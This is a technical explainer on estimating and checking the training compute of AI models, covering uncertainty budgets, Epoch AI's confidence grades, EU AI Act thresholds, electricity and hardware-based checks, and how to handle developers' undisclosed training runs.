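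ln *F* = √[(ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …]

All the factors must mean the same thing. In this budget, each one marks the limits of a 90% interval.

| Input | Factor *f* | ln *f* | (ln *f*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.033 |
| Duration | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.050 |
| Utilisation | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.065 |
| **Combined** | **1.5** | **0.39** | **0.148** |
| Number format, if unknown | 2 | 0.69 | 0.480 |
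| **Combined, with unknown format** | **2.2** | **0.79** | **0.629** |

If the format is known, the range is 1.4 to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The combined uncertainty factor is 1.5, rather than the 1.9 that multiplying the three factors would give, because independent errors partly cancel. If the model might be a mixture of experts, the wider utilisation range alone raises the combined factor to about 1.9, and the central estimate also falls.

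When the number format is unknown, it accounts for three-quarters of the total squared error. Even a perfect chip count would reduce the combined error factor only from 2.21 to 2.16, so the analyst is better off looking for clues about the format. Researchers rarely used 16-bit training before 2019, so Epoch AI suggests assuming 32 bits for models from that period and the fastest suitable format for later models from large companies.

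### Two scenarios instead of one range

Applying the factor of 2.2 to the estimate gives a range of 0.9 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, which is misleading at the low end. The developer used either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic for most of the run. If the estimate starts from the 16-bit peak, switching to the 8-bit peak doubles it, and neither format would halve it. Treating this uncertainty as a symmetric factor of 2 therefore extends the range too far downwards.

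Two scenarios are more accurate than a single range. At the same utilisation, the 16-bit scenario gives 2.0 × 10²⁵, with a range of 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁵, and the 8-bit scenario gives 4.0 × 10²⁵, with a range of 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁵. The single range starts too low and ends too low, and it is centred on the 16-bit estimate even though the analyst doesn't know whether the run used 16-bit. Separate scenarios are also easier to update, since a reader who later learns the format can drop one.

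Utilisation is unlikely to stay the same in the 8-bit scenario. DeepSeek-V3 reached 44% of the 16-bit peak, which is about 22% of the 8-bit peak. If the invented run were similar, the higher peak and lower utilisation would nearly cancel, and the estimate for the 8-bit scenario would fall to about 2.3 × 10²⁵. Each scenario therefore needs its own utilisation range. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by using the 16-bit peak throughout and looking for utilisation figures measured against it.

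This is one way in which quadrature fails, because an error in the peak speed tends to come with an opposite error in the utilisation. For two inputs whose errors have a correlation ρ, the rule becomes

(ln *F*)² = (ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + 2ρ (ln *f*₁)(ln *f*₂)

With ρ = 0 this is ordinary quadrature. A positive ρ makes the total larger, and a negative one makes it smaller. Suppose the chip count and duration of the invented run both come from a single insider, who mistakenly included a month of experiments on extra chips. Both inputs would then be too high for the same reason. If ρ is 1, their factors multiply, 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, and the combined factor for the whole run rises from 1.5 to 1.6. The change is small because utilisation is independent of the insider's mistake. The effect is greater when the largest errors are correlated.

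### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades, which represent 90% intervals, instead of drawing up a separate error budget for every model.

| Grade | 90% interval | Equivalent standard uncertainty | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ±3x | factor of 2.0 | The developer reported the compute, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | ±10x | factor of 4.1 | An important detail is ambiguous |
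| Speculative | ±31x | factor of 8.2 | Plausible ranges stand in for unreported hardware or training time |

Here ±3x means anything from a third of the estimate to three times it. Each step is half an order of magnitude. The third column converts the intervals into something like a standard deviation so that an analyst can combine them with other uncertainties. This conversion assumes that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve.

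Missing details can lower an estimate's grade, as they did for the medical language model MedBERT. Its developers trained it for a week on a single V100, but they didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. Those details could change the compute by a factor of 4, which is more than the Confident grade allows, so the entry counts as Likely.

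Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-4 Speculative because OpenAI has not disclosed the hardware or training time, and Epoch had to estimate both from secondhand reporting. The interval runs from 1/31 of the estimate to 31 times it, so the top is nearly a thousand times the bottom. At a growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, a factor of 31 is more than two years of growth in compute in either direction.

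The grades are coarse, so the invented run would be graded Confident whether its uncertainty was a factor of 1.5 or 2.2. Each grade also describes the most uncertain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model with well-documented compute can get a poor grade because its dataset size is unknown. Using the grade as the error on compute can therefore overstate that error.

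### The 30% margin for developers

Developers can consult their own logs when they estimate training compute. For the thresholds in the AI Act, the European Commission lets them use any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers have to make an estimate before the main training run begins, when its duration and utilisation are still forecasts.

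Few outsiders could meet that standard with the hardware method. Even with a perfect chip count, duration and number format, a utilisation range of 0.3 to 0.5 leaves an uncertainty of a factor of 1.29 either way, which uses up almost the whole margin. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation in its own hardware examples. If the true figure were 30%, those estimates would be two-thirds too high.

Suppose a developer estimates 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The 30% margin allows the true value to be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so the developer could comply with the margin and still have passed the threshold. The Commission does not attach a probability to the margin, but if it is a 90% interval of a normal distribution centered on the estimate, the chance that the true value exceeds 10²⁵ is about 27%.

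The same ambiguity affects every estimate from about 0.77 to 1.43 × 10²⁵, since a 30% error could put the true value on either side of the threshold. An outside estimate of 0.9 × 10²⁵ with Epoch's Confident grade would have a wider interval, from 0.3 to 2.7 × 10²⁵.

A developer whose estimate reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. One whose estimate is 0.9 × 10²⁵ does not have to notify it immediately, but must monitor its compute closely during training and for the rest of the model's life. It must then notify the Commission if the total reaches 10²⁵ or it becomes clear that it will. Monitoring replaces forecasts of duration and utilisation with measurements, so a developer this close to the threshold could aim for an error much smaller than 30%. An error of 10% would still leave the true value below 10²⁵.

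## Checking compute estimates against independent measurements

The error budget for the invented run came to a factor of 1.5, but it covers only the errors that the analyst thought to list. A second measurement of the same run can expose others, as long as it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. Before relying on a check, the analyst therefore needs to know which assumptions it shares with the estimate, and the checks that are easiest to run share the most.

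### The two standard methods compared

The easiest check is to calculate one model's compute with both the hardware method and the architecture method. Epoch AI did this for a few models whose developers had published enough information, and the two results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the largest difference at a factor of 2, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs.

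Some disagreement between the two estimates is normal. If the 90% factors are 1.5 for the hardware estimate and, say, 1.2 for the architecture estimate, they combine in quadrature to about 1.6, so the estimates should agree to within a factor of 1.6 nine times in ten. A much larger gap points to a mistake.

The comparison is good at catching mistakes that affect only one method. For example, using the sparse peak speed instead of the dense one doubles the hardware estimate but doesn't change the architecture estimate. The comparison misses mistakes that affect both methods equally, because they cancel out of the ratio. If a developer's paper leaves reinforcement learning out of both the chip-hours and the token count, the two estimates can agree and both be too low. They will also agree automatically if the utilisation figure was calculated with the architecture formula.

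Some comparisons use estimates that share even more inputs. Erben and colleagues compared the simple architecture formula with a more detailed one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that the results differed by only about 6%. Both calculations start from Meta's parameter and token counts, so comparing them can't reveal an error in those counts.

### The Commission's Model H

One estimate in the European Commission's guidelines badly fails the two-method test. The annex estimates the compute of eight unnamed models, A to H, to justify a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, one of the Commission's criteria for calling a model general-purpose. The Commission applied only one method to each model. For Model H, which has 1 billion parameters, it took the developer's reported 370,000 hours of training on H100 chips, assumed 50% utilisation and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

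The architecture formula gives the same answer only if the model trained on about 108 trillion tokens (6.5 × 10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) = 1.08 × 10¹⁴), but the largest token count in the annex is 36 trillion.

Model H is very probably Llama 3.2 1B, because the size, the chip and the number of hours all match those on Meta's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*. Meta gives 1.23 billion parameters and "up to" 9 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula yields at most 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of the Commission's figure. The hours and the formula can both be right only if utilisation was 5%.

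Meta documents a 3-billion-parameter model on the same card, with the same token count, and comparing the two narrows down the explanation.

| | 1B model | 3B model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 1.23 | 3.21 | 1.98 |
| H100-hours | 370,000 | 460,000 | 90,000 |
| Architecture estimate (10²³ FLOP) | 0.66 | 1.73 | 1.07 |
| Most the chips could do in those hours (10²³ FLOP) | 13.2 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
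| Implied utilisation | 5% | 11% | 33% |

The larger model needed 2.6 times the arithmetic but only 1.24 times the hours. The extra arithmetic implies a utilisation of 33% over the extra hours, which is ordinary. So perhaps the training itself ran normally, and about 314,000 hours of each run went into something that took the same time for both models. This is only a clue, because a straight line fits any two points.

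Distillation is the obvious possible explanation. Meta trained both models to imitate the outputs (called logits) of its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, and running those teachers takes the same compute whatever the size of the student. Meta lists 86,000 hours of logit generation separately, which counts against this explanation. But processing 9 trillion tokens with both teachers would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times what the chips could do in 86,000 hours at their 16-bit peak. Either the teachers processed only some of the tokens, or the 370,000 hours include part of their work. Meta also cut the models down from a larger network (pruning), and the hours may include work done before the cut.

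Part of the gap may come from the attention arithmetic that the simple architecture formula leaves out. In a standard transformer the number of parameters is roughly 12 × layers × width². The attention arithmetic that the model actually needs then adds a fraction of about

context length / (12 × width)

to the simple estimate. For a width of 2,048, which is typical of a model this small, that is a third at a context of 8,192 tokens and more than fivefold at 131,072. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on the longer context for only about 5% of the time. If it did the same here, attention adds around 60%, and a sixfold gap remains.

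Someone following the Commission's guidance would not have noticed this. In a footnote, the Commission treats attention as negligible when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, which is true of practically every language model. By the expression above, the width, rather than the number of parameters, has to be much larger than a twelfth of the context length.

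Whatever the cause, the hours and the formula measure different things. Erben and colleagues point out that the hardware method captures everything that ran on the chips but can't separate one technique from another. The formula covers only the arithmetic of training the final model. For a model this size, the Commission's rule counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so the lower figure is probably closer to what the rule requires. Using it would move Model H from the highest of the eight estimates to the lowest, and below the threshold it helps to justify. The estimates would still support the threshold, because their median would fall only from about 1.6 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²³.

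### Electricity

Electricity use can provide a check on the number of chips that doesn't come from the developer. Epoch AI estimates the peak power of a cluster as

Power = chip TDP × number of chips × 1.82 × PUE

TDP, or thermal design power, is the chip's maximum rated power, which is 700 watts for an H100. The factor of 1.82 accounts for the rest of the server and the network. It comes from Nvidia's specification for a server with eight H100s, which is rated at 10.2 kW, including 5.6 kW for the chips. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. Specialised American AI facilities had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023, which was 0.29 below the average for all data centres. For other years, Epoch subtracts the same 0.29 from the overall average. With these values, 10,000 H100s need 14.5 MW.

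Real servers draw less than their rating. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined two sets of measurements on eight-chip H100 servers. One came from a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, with a reading every five minutes. The other came from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that had submitted power data to a public benchmark, with readings about every two seconds on up to 64 servers. Together they covered nine training workloads and 116,646 readings. These are six of the nine:

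| Workload | Servers | Average power per server | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 1 | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| Llama 70B | 8 | 7.73 kW | 76% |
| GPT-3 175B | 64 | 7.67 kW | 75% |
| Llama 70B | 64 | 5.91 kW | 58% |
| Image classifier, large batches | 1 | 5.76 kW | 56% |
| Image classifier, small batches | 1 | 4.60 kW | 45% |

No workload averaged more than 76% of the rated power, and even a stress test of the Brookhaven server reached only 8.4 kW. Energy estimates based on the server's rating were off by 37% on average, compared with 27% for those based only on the ratings of its eight chips. The 64-server Llama run lasted only about two minutes, so startup may explain much of its low average power.

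Newkirk and colleagues then fitted a curve for average power *Y*:

*Y* = *P*_idle + β × log *x* / (α + log *x*)

Here *P*_idle is the power of an idle server, about 1.9 kW, and *x* is the number of FLOP each server performs in one training step. The curve rises quickly and then flattens. With separate values of β for language models and image models, the formula's energy estimates were off by 11% on the workloads used for fitting and by 5% on four others. But the largest commercial runs use thousands of servers and may behave differently.

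Power draw is a poor guide to how hard the chips are working. In the small-batch image run, they were busy only 36% of the time, against 77–93% in the other Brookhaven runs, yet the server drew 59% as much power as in the busiest run. Wang and colleagues assumed in their carbon formula that a chip at half speed draws half the power, but these measurements suggest it draws considerably more. An analyst can therefore use an electricity bill to check estimates of chip count and dates, but it does little to reduce the uncertainty about utilisation in the hardware formula.

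Using the rated power also introduces a bias whose direction depends on the question. Newkirk and colleagues considered a cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days. Their curve predicts that it would use 49 GWh, while the rated power gives 68 GWh. If the cluster used 49 GWh, dividing by the rated power would give only 72% of the actual chip-hours. But the rated power is the better divisor for estimating how many chips a building can hold, because operators have to plan for peaks.

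Published energy and carbon figures may be calculated from chip-hours rather than measured. For Llama 3.2, Meta multiplied the chip-hours by the chip's peak power and adjusted for power usage effectiveness (PUE). An analyst who used Meta's 107 tonnes of carbon dioxide to check the 370,000 chip-hours would only be reversing Meta's calculation.

### Satellite images and permits

Outsiders can seldom read a data centre's electricity meter, so they estimate its power capacity from satellite images and permits. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and satellite images show the cooling equipment that removes it. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate each one's capacity from its size or model, and add up the results. Repeated images show when each building gets its equipment. Permits for backup generators give a second figure, because operators usually have to state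 how much power the generators can supply.

Both figures describe what a site could use, which may be well above what it does use. Operators install spare cooling units and generators, and may get permits for buildings that will stay empty for years. A grid planner told Newkirk and colleagues that the biggest problem with AI facilities was not knowing how much electricity a site advertised as 100 MW would actually use.

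The error varies so much between sites that the analyst has to judge it case by case. In a hypothetical case, if the capacity estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and the share of capacity in use to within a factor of 1.4, the combined error in the site's power is a factor of about 1.5, as large as the whole error budget for the hypothetical run.

Converting power into chips adds another error if the type of chip is unknown. In that case, Epoch AI uses the FLOP per second per watt of the chips most likely to be there. For sites several years in the future, it assumes that this efficiency improves by 26% a year. The result is an estimate of the whole site's computing speed. A satellite image doesn't show how much of that capacity one training run used, or for how long, so on its own it sets only an upper limit on training compute.

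### Instruments outside the training software

Someone with access to the machines can estimate compute much better. In 2026 a researcher used a workstation with two Nvidia V100 chips to test whether a verifier could estimate training FLOP without seeing the code. The verifier recorded the chips' power draw, how busy their memory was, and the traffic on the link between them.

The first version of the estimator took the total energy used above idle, subtracted the energy used for moving data to and from memory, for traffic between chips and for fixed overheads, and divided the remainder by the energy needed for one trillion FLOP. The researcher calibrated these energy values by running training jobs whose FLOP were already known.

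The test used 88 configurations of a small language model, varying its width, depth, context length and batch size, with ten runs of each. In each of 200 rounds, the researcher calibrated the estimator on a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The median error was 15.1%. It fell to 12.9% when the estimator used power alone, so including the other two signals had made the estimator less accurate. A small neural network that used all three signals had a median error of 10.4%.

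The median error was 10.4%, so half of the results were further off. If the errors followed a bell curve, nine in ten would fall within about 25%, inside the 30% margin that the Commission allows developers.

This check doesn't require an assumption about utilisation, but it does require others. The "known" FLOP came from software that counts operations from the sizes of the matrices in each step, which automates the architecture method. The experiment therefore shows that the signals can reproduce that count, and any flaw in the counting convention would affect both. The quality of the reference count also matters, because Epoch AI had earlier tried several such tools and found none that handled the backward pass reliably.

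The calibration from the test jobs also has to hold for the real one. All 88 configurations ran on the same two chips, used 16-bit arithmetic and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. They trained on random tokens, and the power readings came from sensors on the chips themselves. Newkirk and colleagues note that such sensors can differ systematically from external meters. This difference matters little when the same sensors supply the calibration, but it could cause errors when someone moves the estimator to another machine. A cluster of thousands of chips also uses power for waiting and networking in ways that two chips can't reproduce. The error rises when the party being measured tries to mislead the verifier.

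### Figures that developers publish later

Outsiders' estimates of training compute could be checked against a figure that the developer later publishes from its own logs. This would test every assumption at once, including those about chips, dates and utilisation. Few estimates are tested this way, because developers seldom report training compute and often don't explain how they calculated it when they do. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, for example, has not been.

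A weaker substitute is to estimate the compute of a well-documented run from what an outsider would have known. Suppose the outsider knew the chips and the dates, and assumed a utilisation of 0.39, the middle of the usual range. The estimate would have been about 1.6 times too high for GPT-3, about 30% too low for Google's LaMDA, and within about 10% for Llama 3 405B, judging by the developers' published utilisation figures.

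Those errors go in both directions, as random errors would, and are much smaller than the overestimate for Beam. But these reconstructions make outside estimates look more accurate than they would be in practice, because an outsider would also have had to guess the chips and the dates. Epoch also included GPT-3 and LaMDA among the models it used to judge normal utilisation, so they can't fully test that judgement. And developers who publish detailed records may train their models differently from those who publish nothing.

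When a developer does release a total, the analyst should check whether it counts the same stages of training as the estimate and whether the developer calculated it from logs or from the architecture formula. A total from the formula can confirm an outsider's guesses about parameters and tokens, but it can't test the formula.

Analysts could learn more from the few compute disclosures if they recorded their estimates and 90% intervals beforehand. If the intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the disclosed figures should fall inside them. Even ten disclosures would be informative, because all ten would fall inside well-calibrated intervals about 35% of the time, but only about 3% of the time if the intervals covered just 70% of cases. This calculation assumes independent errors, so ten estimates that share one wrong assumption about utilisation would provide much less evidence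 than ten with independent errors.

### What a regulator can verify

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method, because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal the design of their models. Epoch AI prefers the architecture method, but the two positions are compatible because regulators can demand documents, such as utilisation logs, that outsiders never see.

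Erben and colleagues also propose that developers report both estimates, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer has broken the reporting rules. That would be risky, because Model H's gap is 9.8-fold with Meta's parameter count and 12-fold with the Commission's rounded one, even though Meta had published the hours, parameters and tokens. A gap of this size is a good reason to ask for the logs, but it is weak evidence of concealment when a small model, distillation or an assumed utilisation could explain it.

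A small gap between estimates doesn't rule out fraud. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates cannot detect it, because the developer supplies every figure. The regulator could make its own estimate from the energy used in training, but the energy data would usually come from the developer too.

Cloud companies are a more independent source. Their billing records show which customers had thousands of connected chips and for how long. Multiplying those chips' peak speed by the time and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute, and network traffic data can tighten that limit. These records are less useful if the developer owns the cloud company or splits the work among several. EU regulators would also need other governments to cooperate, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

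Verifying compute use without relying on anyone's report would require giving the regulator, or a third party both sides trust, access to the hardware. One proposal is for chips to log their own activity so inspectors can examine the records later. Erben and colleagues thought such a system could be highly effective, but in 2025 the technology did not yet exist.

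## Handling training runs that developers do not disclose

Outsiders have no compute estimate for many of the largest recent training runs, so they cannot put error bars on those runs' compute. A growth rate calculated from the remaining runs depends on what the analyst assumes about the missing ones.

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones by relating training compute to capability. The compute and capability records overlapped too little, so the project became an audit of those records. The resulting single-author preprint covers evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa selected 62 systems that the forecast needed or that were historically important, so the counts describe this sample and not AI models in general. The compute figures came mostly from Epoch AI's data.

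| Systems in the audit | Compute and METR time horizon | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Compute estimates exist for 43 of the 62 systems, but only seven systems have figures for both compute and capability. A study of how capability depends on compute can use only those seven. The 19 systems without a compute estimate include every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

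Epoch's current database is much larger. Epoch AI's *Records* lists training compute for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%) but doesn't split that figure into closed and open models. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, is a better comparison. It gives a compute figure for 25 of its 33 models. The other eight, which include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all closed models from OpenAI or Google, which fits Costa's pattern. Epoch also found 22 models that it believed were below 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't confidently rule out.

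Compute estimates can cover every open-weight model even if developers don't disclose their compute. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source releases, and only two met the standard for reporting the compute of the final training run. Some of the others gave chip-hours or a compute budget without enough detail. But 37 of the 41 met the standard for reporting the amount of training data, and anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, so outsiders can use the architecture method to estimate compute.

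Disclosure can also get worse. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, Islam and Zaman found that developers newly met a compute criterion six times and stopped meeting one ten times. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI21 Labs disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

### Missing at random

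Statisticians call data "missing at random" if, among cases that look alike in the recorded data, whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. Despite the name, the gaps can follow a strong pattern. Suppose closed developers disclose less than open ones, and less every year. Their compute figures are still missing at random if, among closed models from the same year, the undisclosed runs are the same size on average as the disclosed ones. This condition fails if developers tend to hide their largest runs from rivals, or hide small runs to avoid appearing to lag.

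The disclosed data can't show whether undisclosed training runs used similar amounts of compute or much more. Suppose developers release ten closed models in a year and disclose about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for each of four. The other six might have used the same amount or ten times as much. The analyst has the same four numbers and six missing values in both cases, so no statistical test on that data can tell them apart.

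Costa argued that the gaps in the audit were unlikely to be ignorable, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is closed. The data could still be missing at random, since all three are on record and an analyst could compare similar models. But the audit has no compute estimate for any closed model from 2026, so even in that case the analyst would have to extrapolate from older closed models or from open ones.

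Changes in disclosure can distort a measured compute trend even when every recorded figure is correct. Suppose the largest closed run uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and 32 × 10²⁵ in 2025, while the largest open run goes from 0.5 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵. Both grow fourfold a year. If closed developers disclose their compute in 2023 but stop before 2025, the largest known run goes from 2 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵, or only twofold a year. If they instead start disclosing between those years, it goes from 0.5 × 10²⁵ to 32 × 10²⁵, or eightfold a year.

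Tracking only open models would give the right growth rate in this example, but only because I kept the gap between open and closed models constant. With real data, checking whether the gap is constant would require the figures that developers do not disclose.

### Dropping the missing runs

The easiest way to handle undisclosed runs is to leave them out and calculate the trend from runs with known compute. People can do this without noticing, because Epoch AI's interactive chart shows only models that have compute estimates. Anyone who does this is assuming that the omitted runs follow the same trend.

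Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) shows how excluding models with unknown compute affects a count of models. Epoch's database had 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had known compute. Since 2010, the number of notable base models had grown by 12% a year, and the number with known compute by 18%. Extrapolating to 2030 gives 155 models from the first trend and 140 from the second. Epoch considered that difference small compared with the gap between its conservative and aggressive scenarios, which is fair for a forecast to 2030.

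The two rates can't both continue for long, though, because by about 2032 there would be more models with known compute than models in total. The 18% must therefore include an increase in the share of models with compute estimates, as well as growth in the number of models. This drift in the share makes 18% misleading as a growth rate for the field.

The newest models are also often missing because nobody has added them to the database yet. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) left out 2024 when fitting its forecast because the data were probably incomplete. Epoch's counts of notable models with known compute had fallen slightly since 2021. For its aggressive scenario, Epoch assumed that the fall came entirely from late reporting and used only the growth up to 2021. This raised the growth rate from 18% to 25% a year and the projection for 2030 from 162 models to 310.

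Leaving out undisclosed runs is reasonable when there are few of them, or when the question is only about a group with good records, such as open-weight models. It is hard to defend when estimating the growth of the largest closed runs.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks (standard tests), so a score contains some information about compute. Epoch AI uses this when it knows too little about a model's hardware, size or data:

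1. Collect benchmark scores for the model and for others whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute to the models with known compute.
3. Read the curve backwards to find the compute at which a typical model would get the score in question.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

In its simplest form, the curve gives the share of correct answers *S* as

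*S* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(log *C* − *m*)))

where *C* is training compute, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *m* is the value of log *C* at which the model gets half the answers right. Reading it backwards gives

log *C* = *m* + (1/*k*) × ln(*S* / (1 − *S*))

Inferring compute from a test score works best in the middle of the curve. An error of one percentage point in the score shifts the inferred log *C* about five times as much at 95% as at 50%, so a test that models have nearly mastered is a poor guide to their compute.

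Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models needed more compute to reach the same score. To test the method, Epoch held back models with known compute and inferred their compute from the others. For the last three rows, Epoch held back the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model held back | True compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Inferred compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Inferred ÷ true |
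|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 | 15 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 38 | 26 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 38 | 46 | 1.2 |

The compute estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That accuracy is useful when the alternative is no estimate. But the test used only open-weight models, and Epoch needs the method mostly for closed ones. Applying it to closed models assumes that their developers get the same scores from the same compute. If those developers have better algorithms, the method will overestimate their compute.

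Two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute allow a rough check on a closed model. Epoch AI inferred 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch put the training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and the duration at 90 to 165 days. With the geometric mean of each range (about 63,000 chips and 122 days), the chip's 16-bit peak and a utilisation of 0.39, the hardware formula gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four times the benchmark-based estimate. Even the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶. Lower utilisation or other work on the same cluster could explain part of the gap. Epoch had more evidence about the cluster and the duration than about the total FLOP, so I would give the hardware estimate more weight.

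Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark inference for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when answering and so may not follow the same curve. It also didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later release whose better algorithms would probably have made the inferred compute too high. The method is therefore least suitable for recent leading models, which are also the most likely to lack a compute figure.

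Benchmark-inferred estimates are also useless for studying how scores depend on compute. Because the analyst calculated the compute from the score, the resulting points tend to fall on the curve used to calculate them, which makes the relationship look better established without adding any evidence.

Suppose a benchmark score used to take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach, and better algorithms let a developer reach it with 2 × 10²⁵. Estimating the new model's training compute from its score would still give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A study of algorithmic efficiency that used this estimate would find no improvement, and a study of compute growth would find a threefold increase that never happened. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such estimates from any analysis that compares benchmark scores with compute, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

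This could affect Costa's seven systems too. Epoch inferred the compute of several closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from benchmarks. If any of those are among the seven, even fewer systems are usable. The problem would remain even though METR's tasks aren't the benchmarks Epoch used, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

### Bounding the missing values

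Instead of filling a gap with one number, an analyst can choose the lowest and highest values that seem possible and calculate the answer for each. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Take about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and suppose that an undisclosed run of September 2026 used between 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁷. These limits are only for illustration. The two dates are 3.5 years apart, so annual growth is between

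(5 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10²⁵)^(1/3.5) = 25^(1/3.5) ≈ 2.5

and

(5 × 10²⁷ / 2 × 10²⁵)^(1/3.5) = 250^(1/3.5) ≈ 4.8.

The doubling time is between about five and nine months. Growth could have continued at four- to fivefold a year or slowed a lot, but on these assumptions it can't have stopped or reached tenfold. Proof that the run used less than 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would show that growth had been slower than fourfold a year, because fourfold growth for 3.5 years is a 128-fold increase.

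This range is only as reliable as the limits used to calculate it. It is not a confidence interval, so it is not evidence that growth is probably near the middle. The calculation also treats the GPT-4 figure as exact. If that figure could be wrong by a factor of 2 either way, the range widens to between 2.1 and 5.9.

Hardware can limit how large an undisclosed run could be. At a utilisation of 0.39, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 150,000 H100s running for 100 days, and 5 × 10²⁷ takes 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents outside estimates of the total computing capacity of five leading developers, and no run can use more than its developer has. Actual runs may be far below that ceiling, since Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic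 data and other research.

When a developer doesn't disclose a training run's compute, I think the default should be to give bounds rather than a single estimate. Estimating compute from benchmark scores can help narrow those bounds if the model is similar to the ones used to fit the curve relating scores to compute, as long as the result isn't then used to study benchmarks. Wide bounds may not answer the question, but in that case a single number would have hidden the uncertainty.

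### Did GPT-5 break the trend?

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number GPT generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that continuing this pattern would have put GPT-5's pre-training at about 10²⁷ FLOP. An analyst who estimated the undisclosed figure from the trend would have used that number.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, most language models got around 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. For example, with post-training spending held at $2 million, $20 million of pre-training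 could match what had previously taken $200 million.

Epoch argues that OpenAI would have chosen to use less compute because applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments, training data and time, while competitors were pressing it to release something. So OpenAI probably took a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could. The argument is plausible, but it relies on OpenAI's incentives and constraints rather than a published compute total.

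Accepting it changes the growth rate considerably. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. Starting from Epoch's figure for GPT-4, the options are:

| Assumption about GPT-5 | Compute (FLOP) | Growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| It continued the GPT pattern | 10²⁷ | 4.9x a year |
| It used less than GPT-4.5, estimated from hardware | below 2.6 × 10²⁶ | below 2.8x a year |
| It used less than GPT-4.5, inferred from benchmarks | below 6.4 × 10²⁵ | below 1.6x a year |

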